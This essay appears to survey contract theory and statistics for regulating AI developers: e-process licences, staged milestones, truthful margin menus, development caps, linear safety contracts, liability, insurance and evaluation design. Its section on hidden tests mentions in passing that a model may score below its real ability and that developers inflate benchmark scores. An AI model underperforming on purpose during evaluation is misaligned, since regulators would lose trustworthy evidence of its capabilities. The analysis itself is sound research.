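In the contract described so far, the developer commits to a number of trials before it starts. Most developers would rather watch the results and stop when they look good. In the earlier example, entry costs $2 million and approval is worth $400 million. Suppose the regulator accepts either 528 trials without a failure or 740 trials with at most one. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1%, which is just unsafe, passes each test slightly less than 0.5% of the time. But its developer can run 528 trials, stop if there are no failures, and otherwise continue to 740. The model then passes 0.81% of the time, so the developer expects to collect $3.2 million, which is more than the $2 million entry cost. If the regulator also accepted longer tests with two failures, three failures and so on, each with the same error rate, the model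 would be certain to pass one eventually.

### Evidence that allows for early stopping

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas solve this problem with an *e-process*, a running version of the e-value. If the model fails the requirement, the value of the e-process when the developer stops testing is at most 1 on average. This holds for any stopping rule that depends only on the results so far.

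The graded licence described earlier, with multipliers of 1.01 and 0.01, is an e-process once divided by its $2 million cost. Each trial is a fair bet for a model with a failure rate of 1% and a losing bet for a worse model. No stopping rule can make a series of such bets profitable on average when the player cannot go into debt.

A contract that pays once, at the end, deters every failing developer under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by *C* is an e-process. Such a contract is safe for the regulator and also helps developers with borderline models, who can choose how much to bet before each trial. A developer whose model fails once in 200 trials could choose a bet that multiplies its evidence by 1.005 after a clean trial and by 0.505 after a failure. This bet is also fair at a failure rate of 1%. The developer's evidence then grows on average and reaches 200, enough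 for the $400 million licence, after about 3,400 trials. The same model had a 7% chance of passing the 528-trial test. An unsafe model has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200.

The developer pays *C* once, on entry, and the contract does not include the cost of extra trials. If developers also had to pay for those trials, failing developers would have even less reason to enter, but so would borderline ones. Bates and colleagues earlier proposed a version in which each stage has its own cost, and the developer can withdraw part of its licence and stake the rest on the next stage. In that version, the maximum number of stages must be fixed in advance.

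The guarantee also applies only if the model stays the same. A developer that sees each failure as it happens could patch the model against that kind of request and continue the test. The later trials would then provide little evidence about how the model handles requests that the test leaves out.

### Staged deployment as a budget

A developer may not want to wait for thousands of trials before it earns anything. Under a staged schedule, the regulator releases part of the reward each time the evidence reaches a set level, called a milestone, and does not take it back if the evidence later weakens.

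To see what a milestone costs, suppose a failing developer stops the first time its evidence reaches level *a*. Its evidence is then at least *a* if it gets there and at least zero otherwise, so the average is at least *a* times the chance of getting there. That average cannot exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1/*a*, a result known as Ville's inequality. A payment of *r* at level *a* is therefore worth at most *r*/*a* to a failing developer. The regulator deters all failing developers if these amounts add up to no more than *C*:

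*r*₁/*a*₁ + *r*₂/*a*₂ + … ≤ *C*.

With *C* at $2 million, the following schedule uses the whole budget. The last column assumes a multiplier of 1.01 for each clean trial.

| Evidence level | Extra earnings allowed | Most that a failing developer can expect from them | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $0.5 million | 232 |
| 100 | $50 million | $0.5 million | 463 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 million | $1 million | 695 |

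The paper's main example is a drug regulator that grants conditional approval on interim evidence and widens it later. An AI developer could be allowed to run a trial with a few customers after the first milestone, release the model more widely after the second and put it on general sale after the third.

Early access uses much of the budget. Without the first milestone, the regulator could raise the last payment by $500 million. A failing developer that enters by mistake also has up to a 10% chance of reaching the first stage, so the regulator should limit the possible harm at that stage as well as the revenue. It could keep the power to halt deployment if the evidence worsens. This would only reduce what failing developers expect to earn, so the scheme would stay within the budget.

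If the regulator paid *C* times the highest level the evidence ever reached, a failing developer might expect to receive nearly eight times its fee, because the chances of reaching each level, up to a cap of 1,000, add up to as much as 1 + ln 1,000. The regulator therefore has to scale the payment down, using a formula called an adjuster. For example, if the highest level so far is *y*, a total payment of *C*(√*y* − 1) uses exactly the same budget as the table.

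### Honest claims about safety margins

The regulator may also want to know how far a model exceeds the requirement, perhaps to decide how closely to monitor it. Ramdas considers a test result *X* that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The product meets the requirement if μ is above zero. For an AI model, *X* could be its score on a safety test minus the lowest acceptable score, so μ would be its average safety margin. The developer states a margin *m* before the test.

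An obvious reward is *C* times the likelihood ratio between the claimed margin and a margin of zero:

exp(*mX*/σ² − *m*²/2σ²).

The average of this ratio is exp(*m*μ/σ²). If μ is zero, the average is 1 whatever margin the developer claims, so the reward deters failing developers. If μ is positive, the average rises with *m* without limit. When μ and σ are both 1, an honest developer can expect to receive 2.7 times its fee on average, and one that claims a margin of 3 can expect 20 times. The exaggerated claim earns more than the fee only 31% of the time, compared with 69% for the honest one, but its payouts are large enough that any developer interested only in average profit will exaggerate.

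If the developer also states the standard deviation, a failing developer can profit. Suppose the regulator puts the claimed value *s* into the formula in place of σ. When the true margin is zero, the average becomes

exp(*m*²(σ² − *s*²)/2*s*⁴),

which is above 1 whenever *s* is less than σ. A developer with a true margin of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 could claim 0.5 for both and expect about 4.5 times its fee. Each reward on the menu therefore has to deter failing developers at every possible standard deviation, not just the one they claim.

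Ramdas's solution pays *C* times

1 + η[*K*(*X* − *m*) − *K*(*X*)], where *K*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2*a*).

The function *K* is a smooth bump centred on zero. The regulator sets its width through *a* and chooses η between 0 and 1. The developer earns a bonus when the result is close to its claim and pays a penalty when the result is close to zero. A failing developer's results centre on zero or below, so they are on average nearer to zero than to any positive claim, and it expects to lose money. A compliant developer does best by claiming μ exactly, whatever σ is, so neither the developer nor the regulator needs to know σ or hold a prior over it. With η at 0.9 and *a* at 1, the honest developer above expects 1.14 times its fee, and the one that claims 3 expects 0.74 times. For developers that know σ, a separate menu makes it best to report both numbers honestly.

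These rewards are always less than twice the fee, which is far too little to serve as a licence for a valuable model. Ramdas therefore adds a second part that grows with the evidence and does not depend on the claim. Honesty is still optimal under the combined reward, but only slightly better than overstating the margin. Suppose the fee is $2 million, each part has half the weight, there are ten results, and μ and σ are both 1. The developer then expects about $41 million from the second part. When η is 0.9, claiming a margin of 1.5 instead of 1 lowers its expected reward by at most about $68,000, whatever width the regulator chooses. A developer might accept that loss if overstating its margin could impress investors.

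Ramdas then drops the bell curve and assumes only that results cannot be negative and that a compliant product has a mean above 1. One observation is no longer enough to get developers to reveal their means if the regulator also wants each reward to be *admissible*. A reward is admissible if the regulator could not raise the payment for any result without lowering it for another or attracting failing developers. Every admissible reward based on one observation has the form 1 + λ(*X* − 1), with λ between 0 and 1. All compliant developers prefer the highest λ on offer, so the regulator learns nothing about their means from their choices. Two independent observations are enough, because their average estimates the mean and their product estimates its square. The regulator can vary the weights on the average and the product so that each mean has its own best claim. A menu based on one observation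 can still be truthful if the regulator accepts rewards that are lower than they need to be.

However, if results can be arbitrarily bad, no number of observations is enough. For any good product, there is a failing one that behaves identically except for a tiny chance of a disaster large enough to bring its average result down to zero. A finite test will probably miss the disaster, so a reward that attracts the good product's developer also attracts the failing product's developer. This problem arises for AI if the requirement is about average harm and nobody can say how large the harm might be. A limit on the failure rate avoids it because each trial counts only as a pass or a failure.

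### Developers that doubt their models or dislike risk

For developers unsure whether their models are safe, the earlier limit on the unsafe share of passing models was τ*R*/*C*, where τ is the test's error rate. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) tightens this limit by multiplying it by (*R* − *C*)/((1 − τ)*R*). In the AI example, the number of trials needed for a 25% limit falls only from 666 to 665. The improvement matters more when the test is expensive compared with the value of approval. If the test costs *C* = 10, approval is worth *R* = 25 and τ is 20%, the limit falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the regulator also knows that a safe product passes 56% of the time, the limit is 22%, and a developer that enters must believe its product has at most a 45% chance of being unsafe. Without more information about developers, the limit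 cannot be lowered further, because a developer could hold a belief for which the unsafe share equals the limit.

Shi and colleagues also consider developers that dislike risk. Such a developer enters only if doing so raises its expected *utility*, a measure of how much it values its wealth, in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. In one case, which they call highly risk-averse, utility is proportional to wealth raised to the power 0.3. In the AI example, a developer with this utility, worth $20 million and holding an unsafe model, would enter only if the model had at least a 2% chance of passing. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about average profit, would enter at 0.5%. The regulator could therefore require 387 clean trials instead of 528, but a model that fails on average once in 200 trials would then pass 14% of the time instead of 7%. For a company worth $20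 billion, the same utility function reduces the requirement only to 527 trials, because a $2 million loss is trivial to a company that size.

If the regulator wrongly assumes developers are cautious, a risk-neutral developer with an unsafe model expects to collect about $8 million from the 387-trial test. If it assumes risk neutrality but developers are cautious, failing developers still stay out, but so do some compliant ones. Risk neutrality is therefore the safer assumption unless developers seek risk, as investors hoping for one enormous success might want them to. If the $20 million developer's utility were the square of its wealth, deterring it would take about 770 clean trials. The theorems of Shi and colleagues do not cover risk-seeking developers.

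### Menus that reveal a developer's doubts

A single test for all developers is either too strict for those with good reason to be confident or too loose for the rest. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) describes menus that lead each developer to reveal *q*, its own probability that its product fails the requirement. Each menu item combines a test, a fee and a reward.

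Suppose, as an invented example, that unsafe AI models fail 1% of trials, safe ones fail 0.01%, and the regulator wants at most 5% of approved models to be unsafe. A developer with *q* = 20% then needs 157 clean trials, and one with *q* = 80% needs 436. The regulator could offer the two contracts below. The figures are expected profits in millions of dollars, with the cost of the trials included in the fee.

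| Developer's own chance of being unsafe | 436 trials, fee $60 million, licence $300 million | 157 trials, fee $150 million, licence $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170.5 | 181.5 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −5.2 |
| 100% | −56.2 | −67.4 |

A developer that is confident its model is safe chooses the short test, one that has doubts chooses the long test, and one that knows its model is unsafe takes neither. The regulator doesn't need to know how many developers of each type there are.

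The general rule holds because a developer's expected profit from any one contract is a straight line in *q*. Each developer picks the contract whose line is highest at its own *q*, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is a convex curve. Shi and colleagues show that every menu that separates developers this way gives a strictly convex, decreasing profit curve that never falls below zero, and that every such curve gives a menu that separates them. Proper scoring rules for forecasters have the same structure.

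The menu produces the same statistical errors as a regulator that knew every developer's *q*, because each developer takes the test that the informed regulator would have chosen for it. Whatever the mix of developers, the menu therefore approves as many good products as possible for a given limit on the unsafe share, or minimises a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. The informed regulator could collect more in fees, however. It could raise the confident developer's fee until it took the whole $181.5 million profit. The real regulator can raise the fee for the short test only to just under $161 million, because above that the confident developer would switch to the long test. At that limit, separating the developers costs the regulator almost nothing compared with offering everyone the long test.

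A regulator can match the informed regulator and still fail to prevent harm. If the confident developer is wrong about its model, the model has a 21% chance of passing the short test, compared with 1.3% for the long one. The short test also raises a safe model's chance of passing from 96% to 98%. A regulator that fears a single disastrous approval would probably give everyone the long test.

The menu also depends on the regulator's ability to vary the reward. If approval were worth $400 million under either contract, the short test would be worth an extra $24 million to the confident developer and an extra $64 million to the doubtful one, so the doubtful developer would accept any surcharge that the confident one would. Shi and colleagues show that, when the reward is fixed, a menu can separate developers only if a looser test raises the chance of passing more for compliant products than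 for failing ones. In this example, the short test raises an unsafe model's chance of passing by 19 percentage points and a safe model's by less than 3. The regulator must also know how often a safe model passes each test, which is more than the basic contract requires and is harder to know when safe models differ from one another.

Like the single test, all these contracts depend on untampered data and on the regulator knowing the cost of entry. If the true cost is half of what the regulator believes, a failing developer may expect to double its money. Risk aversion does not weaken deterrence, but it can lead a developer to choose a contract that does not match its beliefs about its model. Suppose the confident developer in the table is worth $200 million and maximises the average logarithm of its wealth, a standard model of caution. It would choose the long test, because losing $150 million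 would leave it with only $50 million. The regulator would then wrongly conclude that the developer doubted its model.

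## Taxes, caps and shares of harm when the developer learns in private

A statistical contract relies on test results that the regulator can see, but developers also learn things that don't appear in any test results. As a company trains larger models or takes on more customers, its staff learn more about what the technology does and decide whether to go further. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which charges and limits a regulator should set when it doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast.

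### A charge on entry and a hard cap

In their 2024 model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer can raise the technology's level, which could stand for training compute or the number of users, but can't lower it again. The developer may receive private news at any level and decides when to stop. The regulator announces in advance what the developer must pay for stopping at each level. Both initially assign the same probability to the technology being beneficial. For any given probability, the developer wants a higher level than the regulator does, perhaps because it bears less of the harm. The regulator judges each payment schedule by its own expected payoff when the developer learns in the way least favourable to the regulator.

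The best guarantee comes from charging the developer a fixed fee to take part, charging nothing more as the level rises, and setting a hard cap. The cap is the level that maximises the two parties' combined expected payoff under their initial belief. The fee equals the developer's entire expected gain from going to the cap.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. At level *l*, the developer and the regulator each gain 10*l* if it is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer loses *l*² and the regulator loses 9*l*². Their combined expected payoff is 16*l* − 2*l*², which peaks at level 4. The developer expects to gain 28.8 at that level, so the charge is 28.8. The regulator also expects to gain 3.2 from the technology itself, for a total of 32. With no rule, a developer that learned nothing would go to level 20, and the regulator would expect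 to lose 560.

A developer never has a reason to refuse the charge. It can always ignore what it learns in private and go to the cap, so private information cannot lower its expected gain.

Because the developer pays nothing extra for each level below the cap, it stops early only when it has bad news about the technology. News bad enough to stop the developer would also stop the regulator, which is more cautious. For instance, if the developer learned the truth at level 1, it would stop there if the technology was harmful and continue to level 4 if it was beneficial, and the regulator's expected payoff would rise from 32 to 59. A tax on each extra level, by contrast, could make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue.

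The cap stops every developer that is still going, however optimistic it is. The regulator would want a developer with very strong evidence of safety to continue, but a developer with weak evidence would also claim to have strong evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no payment schedule separates the two without lowering the guarantee. No other rule can guarantee more than 32 either, because the developer might learn nothing. The two parties would then have at most 32 to share, and the developer would refuse to take part at a loss.

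### What goes wrong with a tax on each level

With a tax of 4 per level and no cap, a developer that learns nothing goes to level 10, and the regulator loses 60 on average. The regulator can lose far more if the developer learns in other ways. Suppose the developer learns nothing up to level 10. After that, a developer with a harmful technology may receive bad news at any level, with a chance just high enough that a developer that hears nothing is willing to continue. By level 100, about 88% of developers with harmful technologies have received bad news and stopped. The other 12% are 97% sure that their technology is beneficial. Even after counting the tax, the regulator expects to lose about 2,735 if the highest possible level is 100, and about 31,300 if it is 1,000.

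In this example, any tax below 8 leads to unlimited losses. A tax of 8 or more would stop an uninformed developer from starting, so the regulator could not guarantee itself anything above zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the worst-case learning process takes this form for a wide class of payment schedules. They consider it a natural way to learn about technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since each period without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident. A tax that rises steeply enough also limits the loss, and a hard cap is the extreme version of such a tax.

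In the example, the regulator values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of harm avoided. If it placed no value on revenue, it would lower the cap from 4 to about 2.2, the level it prefers under the initial belief, and its guarantee would be 8.9. An agency funded by its fees would therefore have a reason to set a looser cap.

If the regulator knows only a set of possible payoffs for the developer, a charge and a cap are still best, with the charge low enough for the least profitable developer in the set. This also holds if the developer chooses how hard to investigate and the regulator doesn't know what investigation costs.

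### Caps that move

Regulators learn too, and in an extension of the model the best cap changes with the regulator's own belief. In the example, the cap equals the odds that the technology is beneficial. It is 4 when that probability is 80%, and would rise to 9 if a public test raised the probability to 90%, or fall to 1 if the test lowered it to 50%. A regulator that expects to learn more from further development may set a higher cap. The regulator should not change the cap based on what the developer says about its private findings.

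*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning that comes with time alone, as when a side effect shows up only after a year of use. The best rule is then a cap for each date, with no charge for staying below it. Under this rule, the regulator does at least as well as it would by choosing the level itself at every date using only its own information. Within the model's broad class of preferences, this holds regardless of how the developer learns, how much of the harm it ignores and how much of the gain it captures.

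If the number of possible levels is finite, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. This matters because a developer that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down to influence the new ones. The same kind of rule remains best if waiting also gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe.

All of these rules assume a common prior on whether the technology is harmful, though their guarantees hold for every learning process and, in some versions, for many possible preferences. If both parties believed the technology had an 80% chance of being beneficial but the true chance was 50%, the cap of 4 and the charge of 28.8 would leave the regulator with an expected loss of 23 when the developer learned nothing. The experts whose estimates of extreme AI risks differed so widely would also disagree about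 where to set the cap.

A cap also requires that the regulator can observe the level and stop the developer. A fine can serve as a cap only if it exceeds what the developer would gain by continuing, and the developer can't pay more than it owns.

### Paying a fixed share of results

In the 2024 model, payments can't depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful. If they could, the regulator might in principle fully align the developer's interests with its own. Koh and Sanguanmoo exclude such payments mainly because harm may come to light too late and the developer may be unable to pay for it. When results appear sooner, a payer can reward them directly.

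Suppose a foundation wants a developer to make its model safer and can measure the reduction in harm in money. It knows of one method, which would cost the developer *c* = 4 and reduce harm by *E* = 100 on average. The developer may have other options that the foundation doesn't know about, including some that take less effort and achieve less. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows that if the foundation uses a single, non-random contract, it gets the best worst-case guarantee by paying the developer a fixed share α of the reduction in harm.

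The known method would earn the developer α*E* − *c*. The developer chooses another option only if that option earns at least as much after costs. Costs can't be negative, so the developer's average payment is at least α*E* − *c* whatever it does. For each dollar that it pays out, the foundation keeps (1 − α)/α dollars. It can therefore be sure of

(1 − α)/α × (α*E* − *c*) = (1 − α)(*E* − *c*/α).

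This expands to *E* + *c* − α*E* − *c*/α. The amount subtracted, α*E* + *c*/α, is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives α = √(*c*/*E*) and a guarantee of (√*E* − √*c*)². With the figures above, the best share is √0.04, or 20%, and the guarantee is (10 − 2)² = 64.

| Share paid to the developer | Guaranteed payoff to the foundation | Payoff if the known method is the only option |
|---|---|---|
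| 4% | 0 | 96 |
| 5% | 19 | 95 |
| 10% | 54 | 90 |
| 20% | 64 | 80 |
| 50% | 46 | 50 |

A foundation that was certain the developer had no other options would pay 4% and keep 96. But the developer would then only break even, so any cheaper option would lead it to switch, even one that did nothing for safety. At 20%, the developer earns 16 from the known method, so even an option that costs nothing has to reduce harm by at least 80 to match that.

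Bonuses for reaching a target do worse. Suppose the known method reduces harm by either 0 or 200, with equal probability. A bonus of 40 for any reduction of 50 or more would cost the foundation 20 on average, the same as the 20% share. But the developer might find a free method with a slightly more than 40% chance of reducing harm by exactly 50. The developer would then earn slightly more than 16 on average, leaving the foundation with about 4. Carroll's proof shows that for any payment formula, some straight-line formula guarantees at least as much.

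A fixed share is also best when the payer knows the cost and average result of every option but not how the results vary around the average, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). As with payments for evaluations, randomising can improve the guarantee. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that a lottery over fixed shares guarantees strictly more than Carroll's best single share. When several parties produce a result together, such as a developer and an outside safety team, Carroll's survey reports that the payer gets no guarantee unless the parties' payments are linearly related to one another.

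### What the payer has to measure

To apply this to safety work, the foundation must put a money value on the harm that the developer's work prevented. It might be able to do this for a fall in the number of accounts that criminals break into with a model's help, but not for a lower risk of a catastrophe, because in almost every year the observed harm is zero with or without the work. The foundation must also know the cost and average result of at least one method, although it does not need a prior over developers. Finally, it needs a baseline, but a developer that expects to receive 20% of any improvement would earn more by starting with a worse model.

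The derivation assumes that no option has a negative cost. This fails if neglecting safety brings the developer a private benefit, for example by freeing engineers to work on the next release. Carroll shows that the payer can allow for this by adding the largest possible private benefit to every cost. If that benefit is 32, *c* becomes 36, the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to 16. If it is 96 or more, no contract guarantees the foundation anything. AI companies racing to release products may well gain that much from neglecting safety.

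### Liability and the limits of what a developer owns

Liability works as a negative share, because the developer pays for a fraction of the harm it causes instead of being paid by the foundation for a fraction of the harm it prevents. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, and always could, it would count harm to others as its own loss. It would then weigh the risks using whatever it knew, so the regulator would not need a prior.

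The obstacle is limited liability, which means a party can't be made to pay more than it owns. In the foundation's problem, it lowers the amount the foundation can guarantee itself from 96 to 64. If the developer could pay any amount, the foundation could guarantee itself 96 by charging the developer that much up front and then giving it the full value of the result.

The effect is much greater with large harms. A developer worth $10 billion can bear at most 1% of a $1 trillion harm, whatever share the law assigns. Suppose its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a harm this year, and a safety measure costing $100 million would halve that chance. The measure would reduce expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected payments by only $5 million, so the developer would not buy it.

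Limited liability also distorts the choice between risks. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion might have to choose between a design with a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm and one with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The second causes ten times as much harm on average, but the developer expects to pay $100 million for it, compared with $1 billion for the first. The fixed share protected the foundation because the developer's payment always changed in proportion to the result, whereas this developer pays nothing for harm beyond $10 billion.

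Koh and Sanguanmoo point to the same problem in finance, where limited liability encourages managers to take excessive risks. In their analysis, payments after the event that are limited in size reduce the conflict between regulator and developer but do not remove it. Their results on caps apply to the conflict that remains, so a regulator could use a cap together with liability.

### Compulsory insurance without loss data

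A regulator could instead require developers to insure against harms they cannot pay for. With full cover and an accurate premium, the developer in the example would pay $1 billion a year, or $500 million if it adopted the safety measure, so it would be willing to spend $100 million on the measure. But the insurer must be able to price the risk, and insurers normally do that from records of past losses.

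*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method will not work for advanced AI. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a model fitted to past claims would always be out of date. The paper recommends that insurers use evaluation scores in place of loss data, much as cyber insurers can use tests in which hired specialists try to break into a client's systems. Insurers would also base rates on a system's specifications and safeguards, and require regular testing after selling the policy. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Several of the paper's authors work for insurers or a specialist AI underwriting company, so they have an interest in this market growing.

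Insurers can use scores to rank policyholders before anyone has made a claim, but to estimate how many claims to expect, they must assume a relationship between scores and losses. Compulsory insurance therefore passes the need for a prior from the regulator to the insurer. If the insurer's prior is wrong, the developer can lose its incentive to invest in safety. If the insurer in the example put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, full cover would cost $100 million. The $100 million safety measure would then save the developer only $50 million in premiums, so the developer would not adopt it.

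The limited amount of cover is an even greater difficulty. Trout and colleagues think that cover for businesses could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. A $5 billion policy would raise the share of a $1 trillion harm that the developer and its insurer could pay from 1% to 1.5%. If the law required cover for the whole trillion and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Insurers also have limited liability, so one with $50 billion of capital has little reason to distinguish between a $50 billion claim and a $1 trillion one.

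A defect in one model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, because three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of AI deployments. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such risks for now, including losses caused by failures of the model provider. For society-wide disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, special liability rules and government backstops. A government that backs the largest losses would again have to decide what to charge each developer without knowing how likely those losses are.

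### A model with known functional forms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) takes the opposite approach and specifies formulas for costs, competition and safety. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the provider can pay for more safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *b* measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them.

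Tsoy uses these formulas to calculate how much each party invests. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit to its customers.

In this model, an audit that enforces a minimum safety level never reduces total safety investment. It has no effect if the minimum is below what the market already provides, and a very strict minimum may lead firms to give up the AI model or drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents raise *b*, which increases investment but lowers profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at a cost to the regulator.

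The size of the fine a regulator needs depends on the assumed formula. As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, total investment is proportional to *b* raised to the power 1/(1 + β). To double it, a regulator would have to make accidents four times as costly if β is 1, but only about 2.4 times as costly if β is 0.25. Whether regulation raises or lowers investment can also depend on the model. Tsoy notes that in earlier work by Laufer and colleagues, which uses quadratic costs and does not model competition between the firms directly, weak safety regulation can reduce investment.

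Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. In the analysis, fines are always large enough and firms always pay them, so it does not cover the developer that bears 1% of the harm it might cause. Audits are assumed to measure an AI model's true safety, so a provider cannot pass by making its model look safer than it is.

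## Hidden tests and concealed capabilities

A developer that knows what an audit covers can work on those areas and neglect the rest, and one that chooses its own tests can pick uninformative ones. A model may also score below its real ability. Anyone who pays for test results therefore has to consider how the payments will change what developers build and what they disclose.

### How often to test

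Suppose a developer saves *G* by neglecting safety work in one area, such as stopping its model from helping with fraud, and loses *L* if a test finds the neglect. If the regulator tests that area with probability *p*, neglect costs the developer *pL* on average. Testing with probability *G*/*L* therefore deters every risk-neutral developer whose gain is *G* or less. The regulator needs to know an upper bound on the gain, but not the gain's distribution.

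If a developer gains at most $2 million by neglecting safety work in one area and loses $20 million if a test finds the neglect, a 10% chance of a test is enough to remove the incentive. A regulator with 50 areas to cover can test five at random, provided the developer does not learn which five until it has finished its safety work. If a test finds neglect only half the time, the regulator has to test ten.

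The penalty must apply separately to each neglected area. If a developer saves $100 million by neglecting all 50 areas and can lose only $20 million in total, it would neglect them even if the regulator was certain to catch it. A company that owns only $20 million has the same incentive, however large the legal penalty.

A regulator that can't run enough tests to deter neglect everywhere may do better by announcing where it will look. Suppose neglect saves $5 million per area, so deterrence requires a 25% chance of a test, but the regulator can run only five tests. If it spreads them over all 50 areas, each has a 10% chance of a test and the developer neglects every one. If it announces that it will test only areas on a list of 20, the chance rises to 25% for those 20, and the developer does the work there. Lazear (2004) makes this argument about tax audits in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching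 to the Test*. When auditors are few, taxpayers may cheat on everything, so an authority can achieve more by naming the items it is certain to check.

The regulator could also change the list at random. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that intermittent periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for various police objectives, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. For AI developers, a changing list works only if they can do the safety work after the regulator announces the list and can't easily undo that work when the list changes.

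### Why published tests narrow effort

The *G*/*L* rule requires a test for every area that matters. Evaluators seldom have tests for all of them, and developers respond to the tests that exist. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study "benchmaxxing", in which developers use post-training, the later stages of a model's training, to raise its place in public rankings. They model this as a game in which a benchmark's designer first chooses how to evaluate models, and developers then compete by inflating their scores.

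Keeping the exact questions secret does not solve this problem. A developer that knows a test covers hacking but not fraud has a reason to concentrate on hacking, even if it has never seen a question. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator that wants good average performance over all tasks, weighted by how much each matters to society. The evaluator knows of only some of those tasks, and the developer may know of others, for instance from its private safety tests.

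They prove that no published, fixed set of tests can guarantee the best outcome if it omits any task. The omitted task might matter a great deal, and the model that does best on it might not score highest on the published tests. In that case, the developer would still build the model with the highest score. Published tests can still lead to the best outcome by luck.

Their alternative is to draw one task at random from the evaluator's private collection and reward the developer according to its score on that task. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks the evaluator might have, including some the evaluator has never thought of.

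In an invented example, hacking, biology, fraud and manipulation matter equally, and a model's score in each area is the square root of the share of effort the developer devotes to it. The evaluator has tests only for hacking and biology. If it publishes them, the developer splits its effort between those two areas, scores 0.71 in each and 0 in the others, and averages 0.35 across all four. If the evaluator instead says it will choose what to test at random, and the developer thinks all four areas are equally likely to be tested, the developer spreads its effort evenly and averages 0.5, the highest possible average. But if the developer guesses that the evaluator can test only hacking and biology, the average falls back to 0.35.

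The guarantee therefore depends on what the developer believes, and the evaluator needs no prior of its own. Truong and colleagues show that the social loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of each task, where *B* is the range of possible scores. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not overlap.

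The proof compares the developer's model with the socially best one. The developer's model scores at least as well under the developer's beliefs, so it can be worse for society only to the extent that those beliefs weight the tasks differently from their true importance. The same argument gives a factor of 2 instead of 4 if one bounds the difference between the two models' scores directly.

Even the tighter bound can be far above the actual loss. If the developer in the example assigns 40% probability each to hacking and biology and 10% each to fraud and manipulation, the distance is 0.3. The published bound is then 1.2, which is more than the whole range of scores, and the tighter bound is 0.6, while the actual loss is about 0.07.

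Secrecy helps here because the developer may overestimate what the evaluator can test. It did not help the regulator that had five tests for 50 areas, because the developer knew it had so few. An evaluator that keeps its tests private is relying on the developer to believe it can test more than it can, and it can't easily check whether the developer does. The developer could also learn the truth by hiring one of the evaluator's former employees.

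### What repeated tests give away

A score based on one task is noisy. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over 25 tasks reduces the standard deviation of the score to about 0.06. A regulator that bases a licence or a large payment on the score would want the 25 tasks. But if developers learn which tasks the evaluator used, they learn more about its collection from a round of 25 tasks than from a round of one.

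Suppose there are *N* tasks in all and the developer has seen *m* of those that the evaluator drew. Truong and colleagues bound the loss by

4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*).

With 1,000 tasks, the bound is 36% of the score range after 100 draws and reaches 100% after about 333. Beyond that point the bound is uninformative, because no loss can exceed the whole range. An evaluator that reveals 25 tasks a month reaches this limit in just over a year, while one that reveals a single task a month takes almost 28 years. With the tighter factor of 2, the limit would be 1,000 draws.

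The calculation assumes that the developer starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen *N* draws. If it held them as firmly as if it had seen only ten, *N* in the formula would be 10, and the bound would be useless after the fourth task. Most developers would probably learn quickly, since they can make money by anticipating the test.

The evaluator can respond by changing its tests. In the paper's model, it finds a neglected area each round and shifts a fraction ρ of its testing there, so what the developer learned in earlier rounds gradually goes out of date. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks a round, the number of useful observations, *m*, levels off at about *k*/ρ. With 1,000 tasks and a ρ of 10%, drawing five tasks a round keeps *m* near 50 and the bound near 19% of the range, while drawing 25 keeps the bound near 80%. Evaluators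 can find neglected areas through audits of their coverage and reports of failures the tests did not predict.

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew of four of the eight skills and could use only the 90 tasks that involved no other skills. Each simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

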